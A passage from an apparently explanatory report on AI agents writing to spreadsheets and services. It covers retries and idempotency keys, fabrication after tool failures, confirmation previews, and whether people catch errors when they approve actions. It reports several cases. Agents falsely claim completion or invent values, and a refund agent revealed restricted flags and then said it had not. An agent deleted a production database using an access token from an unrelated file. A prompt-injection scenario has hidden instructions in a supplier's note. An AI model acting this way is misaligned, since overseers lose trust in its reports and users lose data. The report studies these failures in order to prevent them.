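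Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out every possibility except that the first attempt has ended without any effect. An empty search result doesn't meet the second condition, because it is consistent with all three rows of the table. An agent that retries on that basis may still end up with exactly one record, but only by luck.

A key prevents a duplicate write only if the application supports keys and still has this one stored, and the retry repeats the same action with the same content. Adding a key to the retry is useless if the first request had none. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), ordinary code computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. The code should save that key for the retry, because recalculating it in the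 next block of time would produce a different one. Two separate but identical orders within the same block would share a key, and the application would drop one.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it when retrying. When code in the harness attached keys automatically and the services accepted them on every write, the share of runs with exactly the right effects rose to 99%.

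*RetryBench* also supports leaving keys to ordinary code. When the prompt contained only the correct key, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with it in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. The test covers four software tasks with reasoning turned off, so it shows that a model can mix up keys but does not measure how often one would in practice.

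Google's request for appending rows has no field for an idempotency key. A Sheets connector can put a unique code in each new row and search for it before retrying, but the search can't find a row that is still being written. OpenAI's advice to check the destination file before retrying has the same limitation.

The agents in Li's simulation could list any operation whose outcome they considered uncertain and could ask a simulated operator, but they still reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. The agent has usually seen its second request succeed by then, so it has grounds for the claim, but the user would still find two rows for order 1046.

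### Whether the response marks the failure

A timeout is at least a sign to the agent that something went wrong. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues examined how much such a signal matters in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). They wrote 1,024 requests for values that an agent could get only from a tool, such as an account balance or a stock level, and made the tool always return something unusable. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool could answer according to its description. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

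A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool result didn't support, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. The rate of dishonest responses was 14.1% with a short prompt like those businesses use, 10.2% with a neutral prompt, and 24.7% with the prompt that comes with CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The CrewAI rate isn't strictly comparable because the researchers measured it by a somewhat different procedure.

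The differences between types of failure were larger.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt (%) | Dishonest, business-style prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "ok", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| "ok", with a corrupted value | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| "ok", with outdated or unavailable information | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| "ok", without the field needed | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| "ok", with no data | 5.8 | 8.1 |
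| "ok", cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| "error", server fault | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| "error", timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The model almost always passed on errors that the response reported, but when the response was marked "ok", the model often failed to notice from the content that something was missing. The highest rates may overstate the problem, because repeating the placeholder also counted as fabrication. A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" can probably see that something is wrong, unlike one who reads an invented figure.

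The low rate for responses cut off before the value is compatible with the high fabrication rate that Kaynar and colleagues found when agents received partial data. Their agents could still add up the remaining rows, but here the one value the user wanted was visibly missing.

The researchers then changed the business-style prompt to require the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer, choosing "FAILED" for errors, empty results, placeholders and unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Responses to 92 of the 688 requests improved, and the response to one got worse. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result were less effective, leaving 4.5% to 6.5% of responses dishonest. Requiring the line also reduced the rate with CrewAI's prompt, from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas held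 back for the final test.

The tool failed in every request, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. The experiment also covered only reads. A version for writes would need a third value for an unknown outcome, because after a timeout it may be unclear whether "OK" or "FAILED" is correct.

### Agents that are told of a failure and still claim success

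The near-zero rates for marked errors appear to conflict with evidence that agents ignore explicit warnings. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents sometimes fabricated an answer even after they hit a network error or were denied permission. Many of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested went ahead with a cancellation after seeing a count of two matching records.

The design of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool, so an error left the model with no data to answer from. Kaynar and colleagues used tasks with several steps and other sources of data, so an agent could build a substitute answer and had more time to lose track of the error. A count of two is also not an error message, so the agent has to realise that it affects the next action. The models differ as well, and the two zeros in the table are based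 on 86 requests each, all to a single model.

An agent may also have to compare two numbers to see that it has failed. Wang and colleagues show a telecom run in which the agent measured a connection at 27.5 megabits per second and declared the task done, although the task required at least 200. Marking failures clearly removes one common cause of false claims, but an agent can still misjudge or disregard the information it has.

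### Causes, and why a false claim need not be a lie

The evidence is strongest for two causes, both partly outside the model. One is a response that doesn't indicate the failure. A connector's developer can address this by returning an error instead of "OK" when an update changes zero rows.

The other explanation is that the prompt or program gives the agent no way to report "not done". Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. The two AppWorld designs that always wrote "success" are an extreme example. The large effect of the status line supports this explanation, but the line also made the model commit itself before answering and listed what counts as a failure. The experiment doesn't separate those effects from the effect of having "FAILED" as an option. Having the option also isn't always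 enough, since Li's agents could report uncertainty but rarely did after creating a duplicate.

False reports may also depend on how an agent interprets "completed". In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed for the last step and told it that another system would handle that step. The step was still undone, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agents may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. The researchers made both changes at once and did not test this interpretation.

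None of these causes requires an intention to mislead. Sethi and colleagues call a response "dishonest" based on what it says, regardless of the reason. In the developer's browser test, an agent running on Llama 3.3 sometimes logged in, clicked "Logout", and then cited the visible "Login" link as proof that it had logged in. An agent trying to hide this failure would be unlikely to cite evidence of it. The drop to 0.87% also suggests that the model could usually identify a failed result when the prompt made it check.

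These studies measure what agents say and do, so they can't rule out deliberate deception in a particular case. The refund agent that Baek and colleagues describe noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It revealed them anyway, then reported that it had not. The log doesn't show whether the agent knew it had broken the rule.

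## What a confirmation preview can and cannot guarantee

A confirmation preview gives the user a chance to stop a wrong write before it happens. Its protection depends on what the user sees and on whether the application makes exactly the change shown.

### Four kinds of confirmation

Products use "confirmation" for several different displays. A user who asks an agent to mark order 1044 as paid might see any of these:

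| Kind | What the user sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Description in chat | "I'll mark order 1044 as paid. Shall I go ahead?" | The model writes it |
| Raw call | `update_cell`, sheet "Orders", cell "D5", value "paid" | The harness displays the model's call |
| Before-and-after view | Order 1044, J. Patel, 150. Status: open → paid. 1 row affected | Code reads the current record and adds the proposed value |
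| Trial run | "Would change 1 row: D5, open → paid. No errors" | The application processes the call without keeping the change |

The description in chat is the easiest to read but the least reliable. The model may write it before producing the tool call, so the description can name the right order while the later call targets the wrong cell. If the confirmation question is only a chat message, the model can also make the call without waiting for an answer. A harness that holds the call until the user clicks a button removes that second risk.

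The raw call is exactly what the harness will send, and the MCP specification recommends that clients show it. However, a cell reference like "D5" means little to a user who doesn't have the sheet open, so a call that contains the order number is easier to check.

For a before-and-after view, code has to read from the sheet the target cell's current value and the record in that row. If the agent chose D4 instead of D5 by mistake, the view then shows Lee Wong's name. But if the model fills in the "before" values from what it read earlier, the view can show J. Patel's details above a call that writes to Lee Wong's row.

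In a trial run, the application itself finds the matching rows and checks permissions and rules. Many databases support this, because a program can make a change inside a transaction, inspect the result and undo it. Google's Sheets API has no trial mode, so a connector would have to test the change on a copy of the sheet. Some trial runs check very little. The "dry run" option in Amazon's EC2 cloud service only tests whether the caller has permission.

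### What current products show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with research papers and security plugins. Fifteen of the products pause for the user's approval before at least some actions. In most of these, the user approves one command or tool call at a time, but in some the user approves a whole plan, a set of file changes or wider access.

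Confirmation prompts vary in how much they show. ChatGPT Actions, which link customised versions of ChatGPT to outside services, and the general-purpose agent Manus request approval for an action but give almost no context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the raw command by default but shows file edits as a diff, a comparison of the old and new text. Google's Gemini CLI explains the risk when it requests wider access. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the user can expand.

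Wang and colleagues point out that diffs and plans show the user the most, but accompany the less common types of approval. Most prompts are for a single command, and these tend to show the least. A spreadsheet edit through a connector is also a single call, so the user could easily see only a cell address and a value.

The survey relies on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material while another did spot checks. It shows which designs exist but does not test whether they catch errors. Wang and colleagues treat the wide use of approval as evidence that human judgement is more reliable than automated checks. But companies might also choose approval prompts because they are simple to build or because they make the user responsible for the outcome.

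Some products for office work show more than a raw call. According to Coworker's *Understanding Draft Actions for write operations*, the Coworker assistant prepares a card before it changes anything in a connected tool such as Salesforce or Google Sheets. The card contains a plain-language summary and the relevant fields, including the record that will change, and the user can execute, edit or dismiss the action. The guide doesn't mention whether the card shows old values. Without them, a card for changing the status of order 1044 would look the same whether the current status was "open" or "cancelled".

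ModelMonkey, a spreadsheet assistant, previews changes in the sheet itself. Its *Approval System* guide says the assistant highlights new cells in green, modified cells in yellow and deletions in red, adds a description, and restores the sheet if the user rejects the change. A user who sees a yellow D5 next to "J. Patel" and "1044" can identify the record much more easily than from an address alone. The guide doesn't explain whether users can see what a cell contained before. If the agent replaced the formula in C7 with its result, the cell would turn yellow but still display 610.

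### The argument that approval makes a write safe

The argument for relying on approval has six premises:

1. Every write passes through the preview.
2. The software builds the preview from the arguments that will run.
3. The preview shows the fields that identify each record, the old and new values, and the number of rows affected.
4. The data do not change before the write runs.
5. The application does what the arguments specify.
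6. The reviewer knows the intended record and looks.

If all six hold, the user sees every change in advance and can reject any that affects the wrong record. This applies only to writes the agent proposes. If the agent never attempts the change, the user has nothing to approve or reject.

Knowing the record isn't always enough. When the agent calculates a value, such as a total for a report, the reviewer also has to know what the value should be, and they may have asked the agent because they didn't know.

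### Writes that bypass the preview

Many products let users turn previews off. In Coworker, the "Always Execute" setting runs every action in a chosen tool without a card and lists it in a log afterwards. In the products Wang and colleagues surveyed, the most common way to reduce interruptions is to let users permanently approve actions of the same kind. If the product treats all edits to a sheet as one kind, a user who clicks "always allow" for a correct change to D5 also approves the next change, whichever row it affects.

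Other products reduce interruptions by running commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The survey cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox can contain damage to local files, but a write to a shared Google Sheet takes effect outside it.

A product can also ask for confirmation only when an action seems risky. RTBAS, a research system that works this way, stopped every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of useful work, according to Wang and colleagues. They found no product that had adopted its approach, although Claude's Auto mode and ChatGPT's option to approve low-risk actions automatically are similar in principle. This kind of screening is less suited to catching ordinary mistakes, because a check that rates the type of action would treat writing "paid" to D3 the same as writing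 it to D5.

An agent can also use a route that has no preview. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It did this with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided on its own to delete a storage volume. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent used an access token found in an unrelated file. Crane said PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes his main complaint about Railway: "No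 confirmation step. No 'type DELETE to confirm.'"

Railway agrees that nothing blocked the call. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the company explained that its API deleted volumes immediately and irreversibly, while its web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. A Railway employee gives the same explanation in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's data. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

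A confirmation step in the API might not have saved the database. An API sends the confirmation request to the program that made the call, so an agent that has decided to delete a volume can supply the word "DELETE" itself. To prevent the deletion, the request has to reach a person who recognises the volume. The 48-hour delay would have helped even if nobody had seen the call in advance.

### Previews that do not match the call

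Suppose the user approves the sentence "I'll mark order 1044 as paid", which describes the right change, but the agent then writes "paid" to D4, which is the wrong cell. The application has then made a change the user didn't approve.

A confirmation preview can misdescribe the action that follows if the model writes both the description and the call and no code compares them, or if the model produces the call only after the user has agreed. Agents sometimes misreport actions they have finished, so they could plausibly misdescribe actions they are about to take, although the studies of false success didn't test this.

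The harness can prevent a mismatch between the preview and the call by storing the model's call, generating the preview from the stored arguments, and sending that same call once the user approves. Any change to the arguments should then require a new approval, including a change the agent makes after an error. If a user edits the preview card, for example to correct 1042 to 1044, the harness should put the new number into the stored call directly instead of asking the model to write a new call.

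A preview can contradict itself when the model writes its plain-language summary and code fills in its fields from the call. The summary might mention order 1044 while the field contains 1042. The action would apply to order 1042, but a hurried user is more likely to read the summary.

### Details that the preview leaves out

The call that deleted PocketOS's database shows how little a raw call can reveal. Abdelwahab reproduces it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog. Apart from the web address and the access token, it contains only the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier that begins with `3d2c42fb`. A reviewer could see that the call would delete a volume, but not whether the volume belonged to the test environment or the live service. A preview that showed the word "production" beside the identifier would have been far more useful.

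On the Orders sheet, a preview that reads "J. Patel: open → paid" fits both order 1042 and order 1044. The preview needs the order number or the amount, because the two orders differ in those fields. Code can find fields that differ by comparing the target record with other records that match the user's description. The preview could also list the other order, as in "J. Patel also has order 1042, for 80", because a user who sees only one order may not remember that there is another.

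The number of rows matters in a preview when a call selects records by a condition. A tool that updates every order matching `customer = "J. Patel"` would change two rows. If the connector silently ignored the condition, as some public services do with filters they don't recognise, the same call would change all five rows. The raw call looks the same in both cases, but a count of 2 or 5 would alert a user who expected to change one order.

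Showing the old value beside the new one reveals other mistakes. "Cancelled → paid" should make most users stop, but they would have no reason to if the preview showed only "paid". For cells with formulas, the preview has to show the formula as well as its result. Otherwise, replacing the formula for the total in C7 with a constant appears as "610 → 610", and a tool that lists only differences might leave it out.

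Large changes are harder to display. If an agent changes 500 cells, a preview that shows only the first ten rows and a total count won't reveal an error in row 300. Code can group identical changes and list the exceptions separately. For example, it could show 498 changes from "open" to "paid" as one line, followed by the two orders that changed from "cancelled" to "paid".

### Changes between the preview and the write

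A preview can be accurate when it appears and out of date by the time the user approves it. Suppose an agent proposes at 10:01 to write "paid" to D5, and the preview shows that row 5 contains order 1044. At 10:04, a colleague inserts a row above that order, which moves it down to row 6. When the user approves the write at 10:05, row 5 contains Lee Wong's order, and the harness marks that order as paid instead. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because the software checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed.

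The longer a user takes to approve a preview, the more likely the data is to have changed in the meantime. Suppose colleagues change the relevant data once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The probability that the data changes within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 5% for a delay of 30 seconds and 78% for a delay of 15 minutes. An agent that works in the background and collects requests for later approval is more likely to have out-of-date previews than one that waits for an immediate answer.

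A call that uses the order number instead of a cell address avoids this error, but it still marks the order as paid if J. Patel cancels it at 10:04.

Values the agent calculated can go out of date even if nobody changes the target. Suppose the user approves writing the total of 610 into a monthly report. Before the write runs, Mia Cole's order rises from 60 to 90, so the correct total becomes 640. The cell in the report hasn't changed, so checking only that cell would not reveal the problem.

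The agent's proposals can also interfere with each other. Suppose it proposes to insert a new order above row 2 and then write "paid" to D6, where order 1044 will be after the insertion. If the user rejects the insertion but approves the second change, Mia Cole's order gets marked as paid instead of order 1044. ModelMonkey lets users approve or reject changes individually, and Coworker offers an "Execute All" button when several actions are waiting. Neither product's guide covers proposals that depend on each other. A product could group such proposals into one approval, or prepare the second preview only after the user has decided on the first.

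The harness can guard against other people's edits by storing the values shown in the preview and sending them as the expected values in a conditional write. If any of them have changed, the write fails and the user gets a new preview. For a calculated value, the harness also has to check the cells used in the calculation. Making approvals expire leaves less time for such edits but doesn't prevent them.

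### Applications that do more or less than the call specifies

An application can receive exactly the call that the user approved and still produce a different result. For example, a user might approve writing the shelf code "1-2" to a cell. If the connector uses the Google Sheets option that interprets values as if a person had typed them, the sheet may turn the code into a date, even though the preview correctly showed "1-2".

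A change may also have effects outside the record. Suppose a company automatically emails a receipt whenever an order's status becomes "paid". A before-and-after view of the row shows the new status but not the email. If the user approves the change for the wrong order, they can change the status back, but the customer will already have the receipt.

The deletion at PocketOS had a hidden effect of this kind. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation explained this, but Crane said he didn't know about it. A preview that showed only the volume's name would have left out the loss of the backups, which was the most serious consequence.

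The application may also do less than the user expects. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway user meirelon reported that delete commands returned a success message but the volumes remained visible. Thinking the deletions had failed, the user kept repeating them. Railway had queued the volumes to be permanently deleted after a 48-hour waiting period. The misunderstanding did little harm, but it shows that someone who approves a deletion can be wrong about when it takes effect.

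A trial run can catch some of these differences because the application itself interprets the call. For instance, it would show the shelf code turning into a date. It is less likely to show the receipt, since it has to avoid triggering emails and other automations that it can't undo.

### What the reviewer has to know

A user's "yes" is weak protection if the user can't tell that the details are wrong. The retail policy in tau-bench requires agents to list the details of any database change and get the user's explicit confirmation before making it. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents this policy in the experiment with two customers who shared a name and zip code. The agents still wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of the conversations where the lookup returned the other customer first.

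One published excerpt suggests why. The agent told the user "I found your account, Yara" and then canceled an order in the other customer's account. The policy requires confirmation of the change, but by then the agent had already picked the wrong account. A user who answers "yes" to "Shall I cancel this order?" is agreeing to the cancellation and may assume the order is theirs. The policy is also only an instruction to the model, and the benchmark's tools carry out a write whether or not the user has agreed.

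Asking the user about the account didn't always help either. When the lookup returned both accounts, the agent wrote to the wrong one 64 times after the simulated user had answered such a question. A model classified 36 of the replies as confirming the agent's choice and the other 28 as giving a detail that belonged to the wrong account.

A real customer would probably recognise their own email address, which the simulated user couldn't do. But the problem also occurred when a different model played the customer for five of the agents. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, these agents changed the wrong account without questioning it in 10 to 15% of conversations.

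Like a clarifying question, a preview has to contain details the user can check from their own knowledge, such as the amount of the order. Even a user who knows the correct amount may click "approve" without reading the preview.

### Which failures each kind can reveal

The table assumes that the preview appears before the write and matches the call, and that the user reads it and knows which order they mean.

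| Failure | Description in chat | Raw call | Before-and-after view | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial read: a report gets a total of 400 instead of 610 | No, it repeats the wrong total | No, 400 is a plausible value | Rarely, only if the old value makes 400 look wrong | No, the application accepts 400 |
| Wrong record: order 1042 instead of 1044 | Only if it includes the order number or amount | Yes if it has the order number; with "D3", only if the user looks it up | Yes, it shows order 1042 and 80 | Yes, if it returns the affected record |
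| Wrong cell: D4 instead of D5 | No, it still refers to order 1044 | Only if the user looks up D4 | Yes, if code reads row 4 and shows Lee Wong | Yes, if it returns the whole row |
| Overwritten formula: the constant 610 replaces the formula in C7 | Only if the model mentions it | Partly, it shows a number going into C7 but not what was there | Yes, if it shows formulas and not just results | Yes, if it reports formulas |
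| Write not made | No, the model can describe a change and never issue the call | No, the call may fail after approval | No, it shows a proposed change, not a completed one | Partly, it can reveal a missing permission or zero matching rows |
| Duplicate: order 1046 added twice | No, each request sounds correct | No, unless the user recognises a repeated call | Only if it searches for order 1046 and the first row is visible | Only if the application requires unique order numbers and the first row already exists |

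The before-and-after view works best for catching writes to the wrong record or cell because it combines the target in the call with a fresh read of the sheet. A trial run can match it only if the application returns enough detail, since a message like "1 row would change" doesn't show whether the change would be in D3, D4 or D5.

None of the four handles a wrong total well. The preview would have to show where the number came from, for example "sum of C2:C4, 3 orders", so that a user who knows the sheet has five orders could spot the error. Partial reads are easier to notice when the agent changes the records themselves. If the user asks to mark every open order as paid and the preview lists only three, a user who knows there are five can see that two are missing.

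If the agent never issues a write, no preview appears, and a user who expected one may notice. But approving a preview doesn't mean that the change went through, as the Antigravity user found after clicking "Accept all".

A retry can duplicate a write that has already succeeded. If the harness treats the first approval as covering the retry, the user never sees the request that creates the duplicate. If the harness shows a second preview, it looks just like the first, and the user may assume that their first click didn't register. The preview for a retry should therefore state that an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

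### What a good preview achieves

A preview can expose a wrong target or value before the change takes effect, provided that the error is visible in it. For the request "mark J. Patel's order as paid", code could generate the following from the stored call and a fresh read of the sheet:

```
Order 1044, J. Patel, 150
Status: open → paid
1 row affected
Other match: order 1042, J. Patel, 80, open
```

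If the agent had chosen 1042, the first line would show the wrong number and amount. If it had misspelled the status, the second line would read "open → piad". A call that affected both orders would show two rows. In each case, the user could stop the write before a colleague relied on the wrong status or an automation sent a receipt. This check matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

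A preview can also let the user catch an error that automatic checks can't. If the agent chooses order 1042 when the user meant the other one, the write is valid and passes every check, so only the user can recognize the mistake.

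## Whether people catch errors when asked to approve

Even a good preview prevents a wrong write only if the user reads the details and recognises the mistake. If the agent proposes order 1042 instead of 1044 and the user approves it anyway, there are three possible explanations:

- The user didn't look. They clicked "approve" out of habit, or had already turned previews off.
- The user looked, but the preview didn't show enough. It might have read "D3: open → paid", with no order number.
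- The user had enough information and misjudged it. They saw "J. Patel, 80" and assumed that this was the order they meant.

People approve errors for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Fewer prompts may help people who have stopped looking, and better previews help people who lack details. People who have good details but misjudge them need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as a payment record that names the order.

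### How often people approve actions they didn't request

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went further than anyone had asked. Participants saw a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

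One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 40.3% of the unrequested actions (96 of 238 decisions) and 94.1% of the required ones, so they were not clicking at random. Each person spent an average of 142 seconds deciding, or about eight seconds per action.

Some people may have welcomed the extra help, so the 40.3% isn't purely an error rate. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

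The task resembles approving a write because people judged one action at a time before it ran. However, they had to notice actions that nobody had requested, rather than changes to the wrong record. They may also have been less careful because nothing real was at stake.

### Approving without looking

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills a reviewer needs. It is a position paper that draws on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, so it gives reasons to expect these problems when people approve an agent's writes but doesn't measure them.

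The best evidence of what people do at real prompts is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents that ask to run commands, change files or use other resources. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

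In one survey, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read the requests carefully. People probably overstate their own care in self-reports, and nobody checked how many bad requests the respondents had approved, though these requests often concern real changes to files.

About three-quarters of respondents also said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This extra care should help when a write request stands out among many read requests, but it may help less when an agent is updating a spreadsheet and every prompt is for a write.

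Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were correct. We would need to know how many of the approved actions were wrong to tell whether users were careless.

In the forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user describes using ChatGPT to maintain a list of software tasks in Notion, a workspace application. ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a property such as a task's status, and the user approves every time. The user wants an "always allow" option for a specific action or for selected databases, with confirmation only for destructive actions.

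The request is reasonable, but marking the wrong customer's order as paid would also count as non-destructive and go through without a prompt.

Reports of actual damage show that some people switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness. The paper identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of the 105, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do, with some reports in both groups.

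These counts can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many actions users approved without trouble over the same period, and a user who catches a bad command at the prompt has little reason to report it. The counts also don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than a poor prompt. If most users had turned prompts off, most reports would involve automatic approval even if it carried no extra risk. The sample leans towards developers, since 205 of the 290 reports came from issue pages on GitHub, where programmers share code.

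### Looking without enough information

The 31 reports of uninformative prompts involve a different failure, in which a user could read every word and still not know what would happen. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense line of shell code instead of the old and new text. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A short command can be just as unhelpful, since approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code `setup.py` contains.

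An experiment suggests how much extra information can help people decide whether to approve an action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke a restriction set by the user in the scenario.

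In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right. An attacker caused this error, but it would be just as hard for a reviewer to catch if the agent had picked the wrong rows by accident.

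Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved (%) | Safe actions approved (%) | Median time per decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The above, plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
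| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

People approved fewer unsafe actions as they received more information, but they also took longer and rejected safe ones slightly more often. Without adding facts, the last display summarized the combined effect of the agent's steps in one statement above the buttons, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and highlighted the steps that supported that statement.

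The advantage of that display over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers the missing facts more strongly than it supports arranging them this way.

Some unsafe actions, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, were recognisable from the call alone. Volunteers approved 10 of 40 such actions when shown the log and 7 of 40 when shown the consequence display. These cases are the most similar to a preview that names the wrong order, and they show that people can miss a problem even when the restriction and the offending detail are both on the screen.

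The comparison is still limited because the volunteers judged invented scenarios and couldn't draw on their own knowledge, whereas the owner of the Orders sheet might remember J. Patel's payment. They also saw far more bad proposals than most users would. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

### Looking and still misjudging

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface shows the user a trace, a record of the agent's steps with text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

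In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a shopping cart, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the cart contained only two. The agent had wrongly reported a write as successful, but the participant was checking a finished action rather than approving a proposed one.

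One study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that included citations, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, so the formats may not explain the differences.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. On the Orders sheet, "I searched for J. Patel, found the order and will mark it as paid" also describes a reasonable process, whether or not J. Patel has a second order.

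For the final study, the researchers combined the best features into one interface, which linked each requirement and assumption to evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
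| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, too few to show a real improvement in accuracy. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. In this small sample, the new interface made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

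The design may have contributed, because the researchers based their handwritten annotations on the agent's account. If the trace falsely stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface also marked the requirement as met. A confirmation preview has the same weakness when the model supplies the "before" values.

These participants judged answers to research questions, had about five minutes for each, and could search the web. Someone approving a single cell change has less to read but would probably spend much less time on it.

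In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined in more detail where people's checks go wrong. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom had accepted an output and realised only later that they hadn't evaluated it properly. They then ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal.

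Participants left the defect in place in 43 of the 71 such tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

| Where the review stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
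| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of these participants did check, but their checks couldn't expose the defect. In one task, the code for a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A user who checks only that a preview contains "J. Patel" and "paid" makes a similar mistake, since both orders would pass.

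Participants were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had found it. They averaged 5.8 minutes when they missed it and 10.8 when they fixed it, although the second figure includes the time spent on repairs.

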